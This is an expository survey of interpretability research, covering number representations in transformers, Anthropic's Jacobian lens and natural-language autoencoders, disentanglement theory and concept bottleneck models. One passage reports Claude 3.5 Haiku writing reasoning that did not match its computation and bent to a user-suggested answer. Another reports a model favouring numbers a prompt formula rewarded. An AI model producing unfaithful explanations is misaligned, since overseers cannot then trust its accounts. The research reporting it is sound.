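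In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these, and it answered nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

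The network places every number on five circles. On one circle, adding 1 moves a number 14/113 of the way round, and on the others the steps are 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate on each circle by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, then adds up the five scores. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, or 5 in total if the circles count equally. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. That circle alone would barely separate the two answers, but across all five the wrong answer's total is about 1.4.

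When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

A person treats the number being added as one variable, but this network represents it in ten dimensions, a cosine and a sine for each of five circles. If a researcher swapped only one circle between two inputs, the number would have a new position on that circle and its old positions on the other four, a combination that no number produces. Other networks may solve the task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

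### From circles to a helix

Ordinary addition also needs the size of the number, which a circle of ten digits leaves out. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent numbers approximately in this way, with one line and four circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a number's position on each depends on its remainder after division by the period:

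| Period | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

In each row, the remainders add and return to 0 whenever they reach the period. The full code uses nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle, although the sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number.

To test whether GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and patched in an activation for a different first number. Patching in the complete activation raised the score of the new correct answer by up to 8.34. An activation rebuilt from the nine numbers of the helix raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from the nine directions along which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

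Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps. Attention layers, mostly layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later neurons turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines, so it remains a hypothesis that the model uses the trigonometric identities. The evidence is also weaker for Llama. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the helix explained less than the nine most variable directions did.

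Ameisen and colleagues consider their paths compatible with the helix. The circle of period 10 carries the last digit, and the line and the circle of period 100 carry the approximate size. But some of the features they found, such as those for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a periodic description. The studies also used different models.

Finding periodic patterns is not enough to show that a network can use them. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), such patterns appear in the number representations of all kinds of language models, but only some models arrange numbers so that a simple linear readout can separate the groups of numbers. Whether a model does so depends on its data, architecture, optimiser and tokeniser.

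### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as in any other sum, and then converting 14 to February. Language models represent the months as a circle, as they do the days of the week, so the obvious alternative would be to go halfway round it.

The model's mistakes are a first sign of this. On questions with offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but right only 55% of the time when it was higher. If the model added by moving around a circle, going past December should be no harder than going past June.

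Using distributed alignment search, Feucht and colleagues found that the model combines the month and the offset in the neurons of layer 18, at the last token. When they copied ("patched") the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. The patch produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never made a month more likely. Patches from questions with the answer September gave 9 or 21, depending on the offset, so at this stage the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February.

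The model sometimes computed the right sum but still gave the wrong answer. For example, when it was asked which month comes twenty months after October, the patch revealed the sum 30 (10 + 20), but the model named the wrong month.

The researchers also fitted circles to ordinary sums and used them to steer the model's answers on the other tasks. For "four months after March", changing the stored sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such interventions generally worked. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the activation also carry the answer.

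Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, perform most of this computation. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons form groups with different periods. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and ablating that pair moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

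A probe can find the circle of months at the word "August" in every layer. At the last token, where the model computes the answer, the circle reappears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Someone who relied on the probe would therefore have been wrong about how the model adds.

Weekdays fit less well. In the patching experiments, the model behaved as if Monday were 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference. They tested only one model, on questions that count forwards, and did not study how it turns 14 into February.

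### Looking for the carry

None of these accounts contains an explicit carry, but longer sums are hard to do without one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers carrying from models' mistakes. If a model adds the digits in a column correctly but writes a result that is 1 too low, it may have lost a carry. Many errors, but not all, fit this pattern. A poor estimate of the sum's size could cause the same mistake. If a model estimated 36 + 59 as 88 and then chose the nearest number ending in 5, it would write 85 instead of 95.

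Interventions test the idea more directly. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. Probes could decode the carries from its activations. Dalton then chose pairs of sums in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer for one of 64 pairs in an early version and eight of 64 in the final one, and ordinary patching never did. These experiments don't show whether the model stores the carry in a form these methods miss or doesn't use a carry at all.

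*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to represent the incoming carry explicitly, as a position on a ring, when trained on multiplication in a suitable text format. The paper suggests that large models lack an explicit carry because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

In Olmo, a carry had a clearer effect when the model wrote it down. When Dalton blocked the final version of Olmo from attending to its own written statements about carries, its later predictions changed more than when he blocked comparable random passages. An explanation that a model writes before its answer can therefore be one of the causes of that answer, unlike Claude's explanation of how it got 95, which came after the answer.

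The steps a model writes out can still misrepresent how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate unaided, and told it that someone had worked the answer out as 4. Its written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, but the attribution graph showed that it got this figure by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning changed to match. When they asked for the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

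## Turning Claude's activations into words

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation did not match the computation researchers found. In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two ways of putting a model's activations into words without relying on the model's own explanation. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words, and a natural-language autoencoder turns it into a few sentences. Because both use human vocabulary from the start, researchers don't have to label each factor afterwards, as they do with the entries of a sparse autoencoder. But these descriptions may leave out parts of an activation that no word describes, and may mention things it does not contain.

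### A ranked list of words

To build the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to the residual stream at one layer affect what the model writes at that point or later. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream per unit of change in one number at the earlier layer. The effects vary from text to text, so the researchers averaged them over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

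J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token t, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens, and each layer has its own J.

Averaging separates a direction's general effect from its effect in one context. Suppose pushing the activation along some direction raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in each of 100 texts, and that of "Paris" by 3, but only in the two texts that go on to name a capital. The average effect is 0.5 on "France" and 0.06 on "Paris", so "France" is the better label. Judged from either of those two texts alone, the direction would seem to mean "Paris".

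To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own final step, in which a matrix W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

The norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting these probabilities gives the ranked list. Each row of W_U J is a direction for one token and can be called a word vector. Unlike training a sparse autoencoder, computing these vectors involves no random starting weights, so two teams that used the same texts would get the same vectors.

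An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens, another older method, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, and tends to give the answer instead of the intermediate steps. For one question whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". In tests with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found more of them than either older method, even when the researchers averaged over only ten texts.

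The lists can therefore contain words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers, in the order of the calculation.

### Twenty-five words, but fewer ideas

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough word vectors can reproduce almost any activation, even one unrelated to those words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only a few word vectors at a time, with positive weights. The points that these sums can reach make up what they call the J-space. An activation's J-space part is the closest of these points, and subtracting it from the activation leaves the remainder. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the same procedure to directions researchers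 found by other means.

To decide how many words to allow, the researchers kept adding word vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this typically happened at about 25 words. Together, the word vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

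The top 25 words in a readout may represent fewer than 25 ideas. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and looked at the readout after each comma, counting a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present, with one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The model was apparently representing the category "animals" through many animal names at once. When the list switched to another category, the old words disappeared from the readout within a few items.

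Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache and colleagues. Dehaene and Naccache note that 25 is far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. They suspected that many of the words were aspects of one object or scene, and they think the list experiment supports a limit of a few coherent ideas. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while silently working out a sum. The answer reached the top five words in 95% of trials, but in only 72% when the model also had to keep a concept such as citrus fruits in mind.

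The comparison with people is loose because the count of six depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. The limit also applies to each token separately, and a transformer can retrieve what it represented at earlier tokens, whereas people lose the contents of working memory within seconds.

### Changing the words

To find out whether the J-space affects the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues first built a vector for each of many concepts without using the lens. They asked the model to talk about the concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of a concept vector, made from 16 word vectors, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

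They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item that was not among its ten most likely answers. Swapping only the J-space parts of the two concept vectors put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of each vector did so in 5%, and in none when the researchers also held the relevant J-space values fixed. Swapping the word vectors worked in 88%.

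The researchers scaled all these changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so the experiment shows that the J-space part has more effect for its size, but not that it has more effect at its natural size. The researchers also chose the word vectors for their effect on what the model writes, which partly explains why these vectors control which word it reports.

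Words that the model uses but never writes are a harder test of the readout. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appeared in the readout, and swapping its word vector for that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

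Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the animal swap changes a step on the way to the answer. If it changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" overlapped with the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. The researchers also built vectors for the unspoken steps without using the lens. Swapping the J-space parts of these vectors gave the expected answer in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainders did so in 28%. When the researchers held the J-space values fixed, swapping the remainders worked in only 6%. The remainder can therefore affect the answer, but mostly by changing which words are active later.

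This small part of the activation can matter because later layers respond strongly to it. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplified word vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it hardly amplified the vectors that single neurons add.

Replications outside Anthropic have had mixed results. In the same external commentary, Neel Nanda reports testing the method on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers. The experiments on translation and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the team made a mistake. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suggests the questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for "capital city", then swapping the country also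 swaps part of the answer, and the model may never have used the country as a separate step. Nanda still finds the evidence from the Claude models convincing. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method failed on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

### What survives without the words

A fact in the J-space can affect one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that did not name their own language, and swapped the word vector for that language with the vector for another. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the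 readout about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence alone did not show that the model was using it.

In other cases, the information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break them in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared in the readout while the model did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines. The count it uses to break lines therefore does not pass through the words for numbers.

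To see what depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest word vectors at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to write, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its ability to name the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, find the odd one out, extract an answer from a passage, and judge sentiment and grammar about as well as before. It did much worse at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering open trivia questions, scoring well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

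Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which needs the J-space, and automatic processing, which does not. They acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space. For example, multiple-choice knowledge questions and trivia both depend on recalling facts, but performance dropped only on trivia.

### Concepts with no word of their own

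The lens has a vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, but many words consist of several tokens. When the model had to represent photosynthesis, the closest entry in the readout was "phot". To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each of about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write short passages that the word would naturally complete, averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, and adjusted the average to pick out what distinguished the word from the others. When they used these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's activations on a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the nationality in the answer changed from Russian to German. The new vectors worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. However, they sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone still has to choose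 the words beforehand.

The concepts the lens can find also depend on the language of the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda and the two junior researchers found that these tokens appeared after ambiguous text, including crossword clues and text that seemed to be prose until a line break showed it was verse. When they pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model was less likely to recognise puns. They selected the prompts by hand and call the result preliminary. Without such tokens in the vocabulary, the lens could not show this state directly, even if the model had it.

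Even common words may fail to match the model's own representation. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another in questions about its capital, language, continent and so on, and the answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials. When they swapped number words at normal strength, the answer never changed as expected in 48 trials. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that differ from the word vectors. The second possibility is plausible because other researchers found circles in models doing addition, but nobody has tested it here.

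Because the readout uses average effects, it can leave out a direction that has a large effect in only a few contexts, like "Paris" in the earlier example. A moderate effect in every text can also have the same average as a strong effect in half of them, and this difference mattered to people when they judged whether eating yonas causes sore antennas. The Jacobian measures the effect of very small changes, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of larger ones.

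In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find them.

Other methods can identify some of what lies outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the word vectors with the entries of a sparse autoencoder, at most about 15% of the entries lined up with a small set of words, leaving aside those that simply produce the next word. The others mostly tracked details of form, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. The researchers also trained probes for properties such as verb tense and removed the J-space part from them. Past-tense text strongly activated the tense probe, but "past" stayed far down the ranked list. When they told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, "past" rose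 in the list, but the probe's activation barely changed. The model therefore represented the word and the property partly separately, and someone reading only the list could have got the tense wrong in both cases.

### From lists to sentences

A list also leaves out how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a thought about how many legs a spider has or about eight spiders without legs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used whole sentences instead of lists in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

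The method needs two additional networks, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It produces a vector from the description, without access to the original activation. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction.

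The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is text. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Before the joint training, the researchers trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the original text and predicted what a model would need to keep track of at that point. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reconstructions still missed 20–40% of the variance.

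As with sparse autoencoders, the training loss includes no term for meaning, so the two networks could in principle develop a code that reconstructs the activation well but means nothing to people. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score rose. In the final versions, starting from the summaries and adding a penalty for drifting too far kept the text readable, although its quality declined during training. To look for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the summaries may have introduced biases, since Opus 4.5 was guessing what the model represented.

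### True themes and false details

A description can give a good reconstruction and still be partly false. The verbalizer wrote that one text about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the text did not name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out statements about the input text and check them against the text. Statements about broad themes were true more often than statements about names, quotations and other details. Most of the false statements were still related to the subject.

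False statements were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant throughout training even as the reconstructions improved. A plausible reason is that a wrong detail can lead the reconstructor to nearly the right vector. If an activation mainly represents Korean court history, the name of any well-known chronicle from that court could help to reproduce it. The researchers' deletion test fits this explanation. Removing true statements harmed the reconstruction most, but removing false statements on the right subject harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

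These checks apply only to statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, and not to statements about what the model is planning or has inferred. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may add its own inferences. If an activation represented only "a famous bridge in San Francisco", the verbalizer could write "Golden Gate Bridge", and a reader could not tell whether the model under study had made that inference. The Jacobian lens has less room for such additions because it only multiplies the activation by fixed matrices and sorts the results.

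Gurnee and colleagues tried a compromise between the two methods, in which a trained model generates ten short phrases for an activation. They trained the reconstructor first and then froze it, so it could not adapt to invented details, and they required the reconstruction to be a weighted sum of one vector for each phrase. For a piece of faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which identified the mistake. Gurnee and colleagues expect this approach to produce fewer invented details, but it explained only 31% of the variance on average. That figure is hard to compare with the others because it was calculated after a rescaling.

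### Editing the description

If a description captures a cause of the model's behaviour, editing the description should let researchers change that behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, also changed related words such as "carrot", and reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. They then scaled the difference between these activations and added it to the model's own activation.

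With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were incoherent. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the push may simply have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

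Another experiment avoided that problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the formula, and the resulting push made odd answers much more common than a random push did. Neither word was a possible answer, so the edit must have affected something the model used to choose the number. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not appear in the public version of the model.

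The researchers recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by other means. In one case, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but still reported 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. Checking every token would be impractical because each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. The researchers think that even generating the descriptions, without testing them, would take too much computation for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

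## Training networks to use named factors: drawn shapes and knee X-rays

The Jacobian lens and natural-language autoencoders describe networks that nobody trained to use human concepts. Researchers have also tried to train networks to use these concepts.

### One number for each factor

Drawn shapes are a convenient test because researchers know what produced each picture. In the dSprites dataset, a program draws each picture from a given shape, size, rotation and position. A representation is disentangled if changing one of these factors, such as size, changes only one number in it. Researchers hoped that networks would learn disentangled representations from unlabeled pictures.

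Most of them used variational autoencoders. An encoder turns a picture into a few numbers and adds some random noise, and a decoder redraws the picture from them. Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalises the numbers for departing from independent bell-curve distributions. If the real factors are also independent, the learned numbers might match them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence isn't enough to identify the factors behind a set of pictures. Suppose size s and rotation r follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and let u = (s + r)/√2 and v = (s − r)/√2, the same mixture as "Italian" and "old" in the earlier example. The probability of a pair (s, r) depends only on s² + r², which equals u² + v², so u and v also follow independent bell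 curves. A decoder can recover s and r from u and v, so it can draw the same pictures with the same frequencies from either pair, and no number of pictures can show which pair produced them.

The proof also covers factors that don't follow bell curves. It converts each factor to a bell curve, rotates the result and converts it back. Suppose size and horizontal position are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a shape has size 0.9 and position 0.5. These convert to 1.28 and 0, the rotation makes both 0.91, and converting back makes both 0.82. If only the size drops, to 0.5, both new numbers drop to 0.5. Changing the size alone therefore changes both new numbers, even though they are as independent and evenly spread as the old ones.

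The theorem leaves open whether disentanglement can work in practice. Real data may have structure that favours the human factors, and a training method may happen to be biased towards them. But any success then depends on that bias, which Locatello and colleagues think researchers should state openly.

They also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds, and scoring each model in several ways. For one score, they held one factor fixed while the others varied, found the learned number that varied least, and checked whether that number always went with the same factor. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed.

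This matters because a lucky seed is hard to recognise without labels. The measures available, such as reconstruction error, were poor guides to disentanglement. Settings that had worked on another dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in only 59.3% of trials. All seven datasets were simple compared with ordinary photographs, so the problem is probably no easier for more complex images.

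### What interventions add

Pairs of pictures can provide the missing information. Suppose the program draws a shape, then redraws it with only the size changed. Then s changes and r doesn't, but u and v both change. A training method that minimizes the number of variables that change would therefore select s and r.

A change of environment can also help. Suppose size has a variance of 4 instead of 1 in a second collection of pictures. Size and rotation are still independent, but u and v now have a correlation of 0.6. Requiring independence in both collections therefore rules out u and v.

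Causal representation learning is the study of when such data are enough to recover hidden causal factors. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews proofs for several kinds of data, including paired observations from before and after an unknown intervention. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) proved that a logarithmic number of interventions can be enough, even if each one changes several factors and nobody knows which. Counting suggests how so few could suffice, since ten interventions that each either change a factor or leave it alone can give 1,024 factors different patterns of change.

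These guarantees are limited. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) says that the data usually narrow the factors down only to a set of equivalent answers, which depends on the available interventions. For example, if size and rotation always changed together, the data might identify only the pair. Even strong guarantees leave the order and scale of the factors open, so someone still has to work out which number represents size. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore treats identifiability as a claim about what can be recovered, not about which things exist.

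In the price-tag experiment, people had to propose the variables before testing them. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn such variables from a system's measurements. They assume that many small parts, such as neurons, affect one another through a few shared factors. To make the factors identifiable, they also assume that each has "anchors", parts that affect only that factor or are affected by no other factor. They support the method with proofs and tests on simulated systems, but they could judge its results only qualitatively for a network that does arithmetic. The anchor assumption could easily fail in a fully distributed code, where every neuron takes part in many factors.

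### Ten findings and a grade

Radiologists can label existing knee X-rays, although nobody can narrow a patient's joint to obtain a second one. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used such labels to train a network that grades osteoarthritis, a disease in which the cartilage of a joint breaks down. The usual Kellgren-Lawrence scale runs from 0 for no disease to 4 for severe disease (*Stacked Ensemble of Fine-Tuned CNNs for Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading*, 2025). Koh and colleagues merged the lowest two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

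Their model has two parts. An image network turns the X-ray into ten numbers, one for each clinical finding. The findings are bone spurs at four places, hardened bone at the same four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. A small grading network then computes the grade from these ten numbers alone. In the version called the joint bottleneck, training reduces the average of

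(ŷ − y)² + λ Σ (ĉⱼ − cⱼ)²

Here y is the radiologists' grade, cⱼ is their value for finding j, and ŷ and ĉⱼ are the model's predictions. A larger λ puts more weight on matching ĉⱼ to cⱼ. Koh and colleagues also trained the image network and the grading network separately. In the sequential bottleneck, the grading network learns from the image network's predictions, and in the independent bottleneck, it learns from the radiologists' findings.

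The experiments used 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For the birds, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table gives each model's typical error in grading the X-rays and the share of birds it misidentified.

| Model | Knee grade error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
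| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the data. This is probably because radiologists use these findings to decide the grade, so the ten numbers contain most of the information needed to predict it. For birds, the bottleneck made the model less accurate.

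Training a network on the findings also made them easier to recover from it. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to estimate the findings from the standard network, the typical error was 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck.

The main advantage is that a doctor can correct the model. If the model mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, the doctor can change the number for bone spurs, and the grading network will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predictions with values from the dataset, mostly a single radiologist's readings. Correcting two findings reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctor worked with the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether doctors would notice its mistakes.

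Such a correction intervenes on the model, not the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve its grade, so a finding can causally affect the model's output without causing the disease.

A named finding may also have little effect on the grade. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a newer system that grades knees from similar findings. Setting its numbers for hardened bone to zero left the grades almost unchanged. The system relied mainly on joint space narrowing, as clinicians do. The list of findings can also be too short. Koh and colleagues dropped eight findings, including several kinds of cyst, because at least 95% of the X-rays lacked them, so cysts could never appear in their model's explanations.

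Named concepts can still make a model's reasons more stable. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share a wing colour, so each concept had appeared against many backgrounds during training.

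### Scores that carry extra information

Researchers call it leakage when a number matches its label but also carries other information. Suppose a model scores bone spurs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. Among knees with spurs, it gives 0.8 to those with grade 1 and 0.9 to those with grade 2. Its yes/no answers are all correct, but the grading network can compute the grade as 10 × (score − 0.7). If a doctor confirms the spur by setting the score to 1, the grade becomes 3 for both knees, so confirming a correct answer makes the grade wrong.

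Koh and colleagues saw something similar when they reduced λ to 0.01. The numbers then matched the findings less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduced leakage by penalising the information the concept layer keeps about the image, while preserving what is needed for the answer. It concludes that leakage harms how models use concepts much more than how well they detect them.

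One way to detect leakage is to shuffle the concept values so that they no longer match the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test to a model that gets its concept labels from another AI system instead of from people, and found strong leakage. The paper's own model, which uses yes/no concepts and models how they depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

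A low leakage score can mean that a model does not use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and a model called ECBM scored only 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

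A strict bottleneck discards whatever the named concepts don't cover, which can make the model less accurate. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that add an unnamed channel for the rest. This channel can interfere with a doctor's corrections. For example, if a model often misses bone spurs in blurry X-rays, the channel might learn to raise the grade whenever the image is blurry. A doctor who then adds the missing spur would raise the grade a second time for the same spur.

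Earlier work had proposed that such a channel is harmless if it contains all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in that concept's own number. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proved that corrections can still increase the error by any amount when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly.

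Users often correct only some of a model's concepts, since there may be hundreds, and this can also make its predictions worse. Suppose a model rates narrowing one point too high and spurs one point too low, and the grade depends on their sum. The two mistakes cancel, so the grade is right until a doctor corrects only one of them. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for any correction that raises the error. Combined with an existing penalty on the error after all corrections, it made harmful corrections much rarer and the harm they did much smaller, without reducing accuracy.

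### Whose vocabulary?

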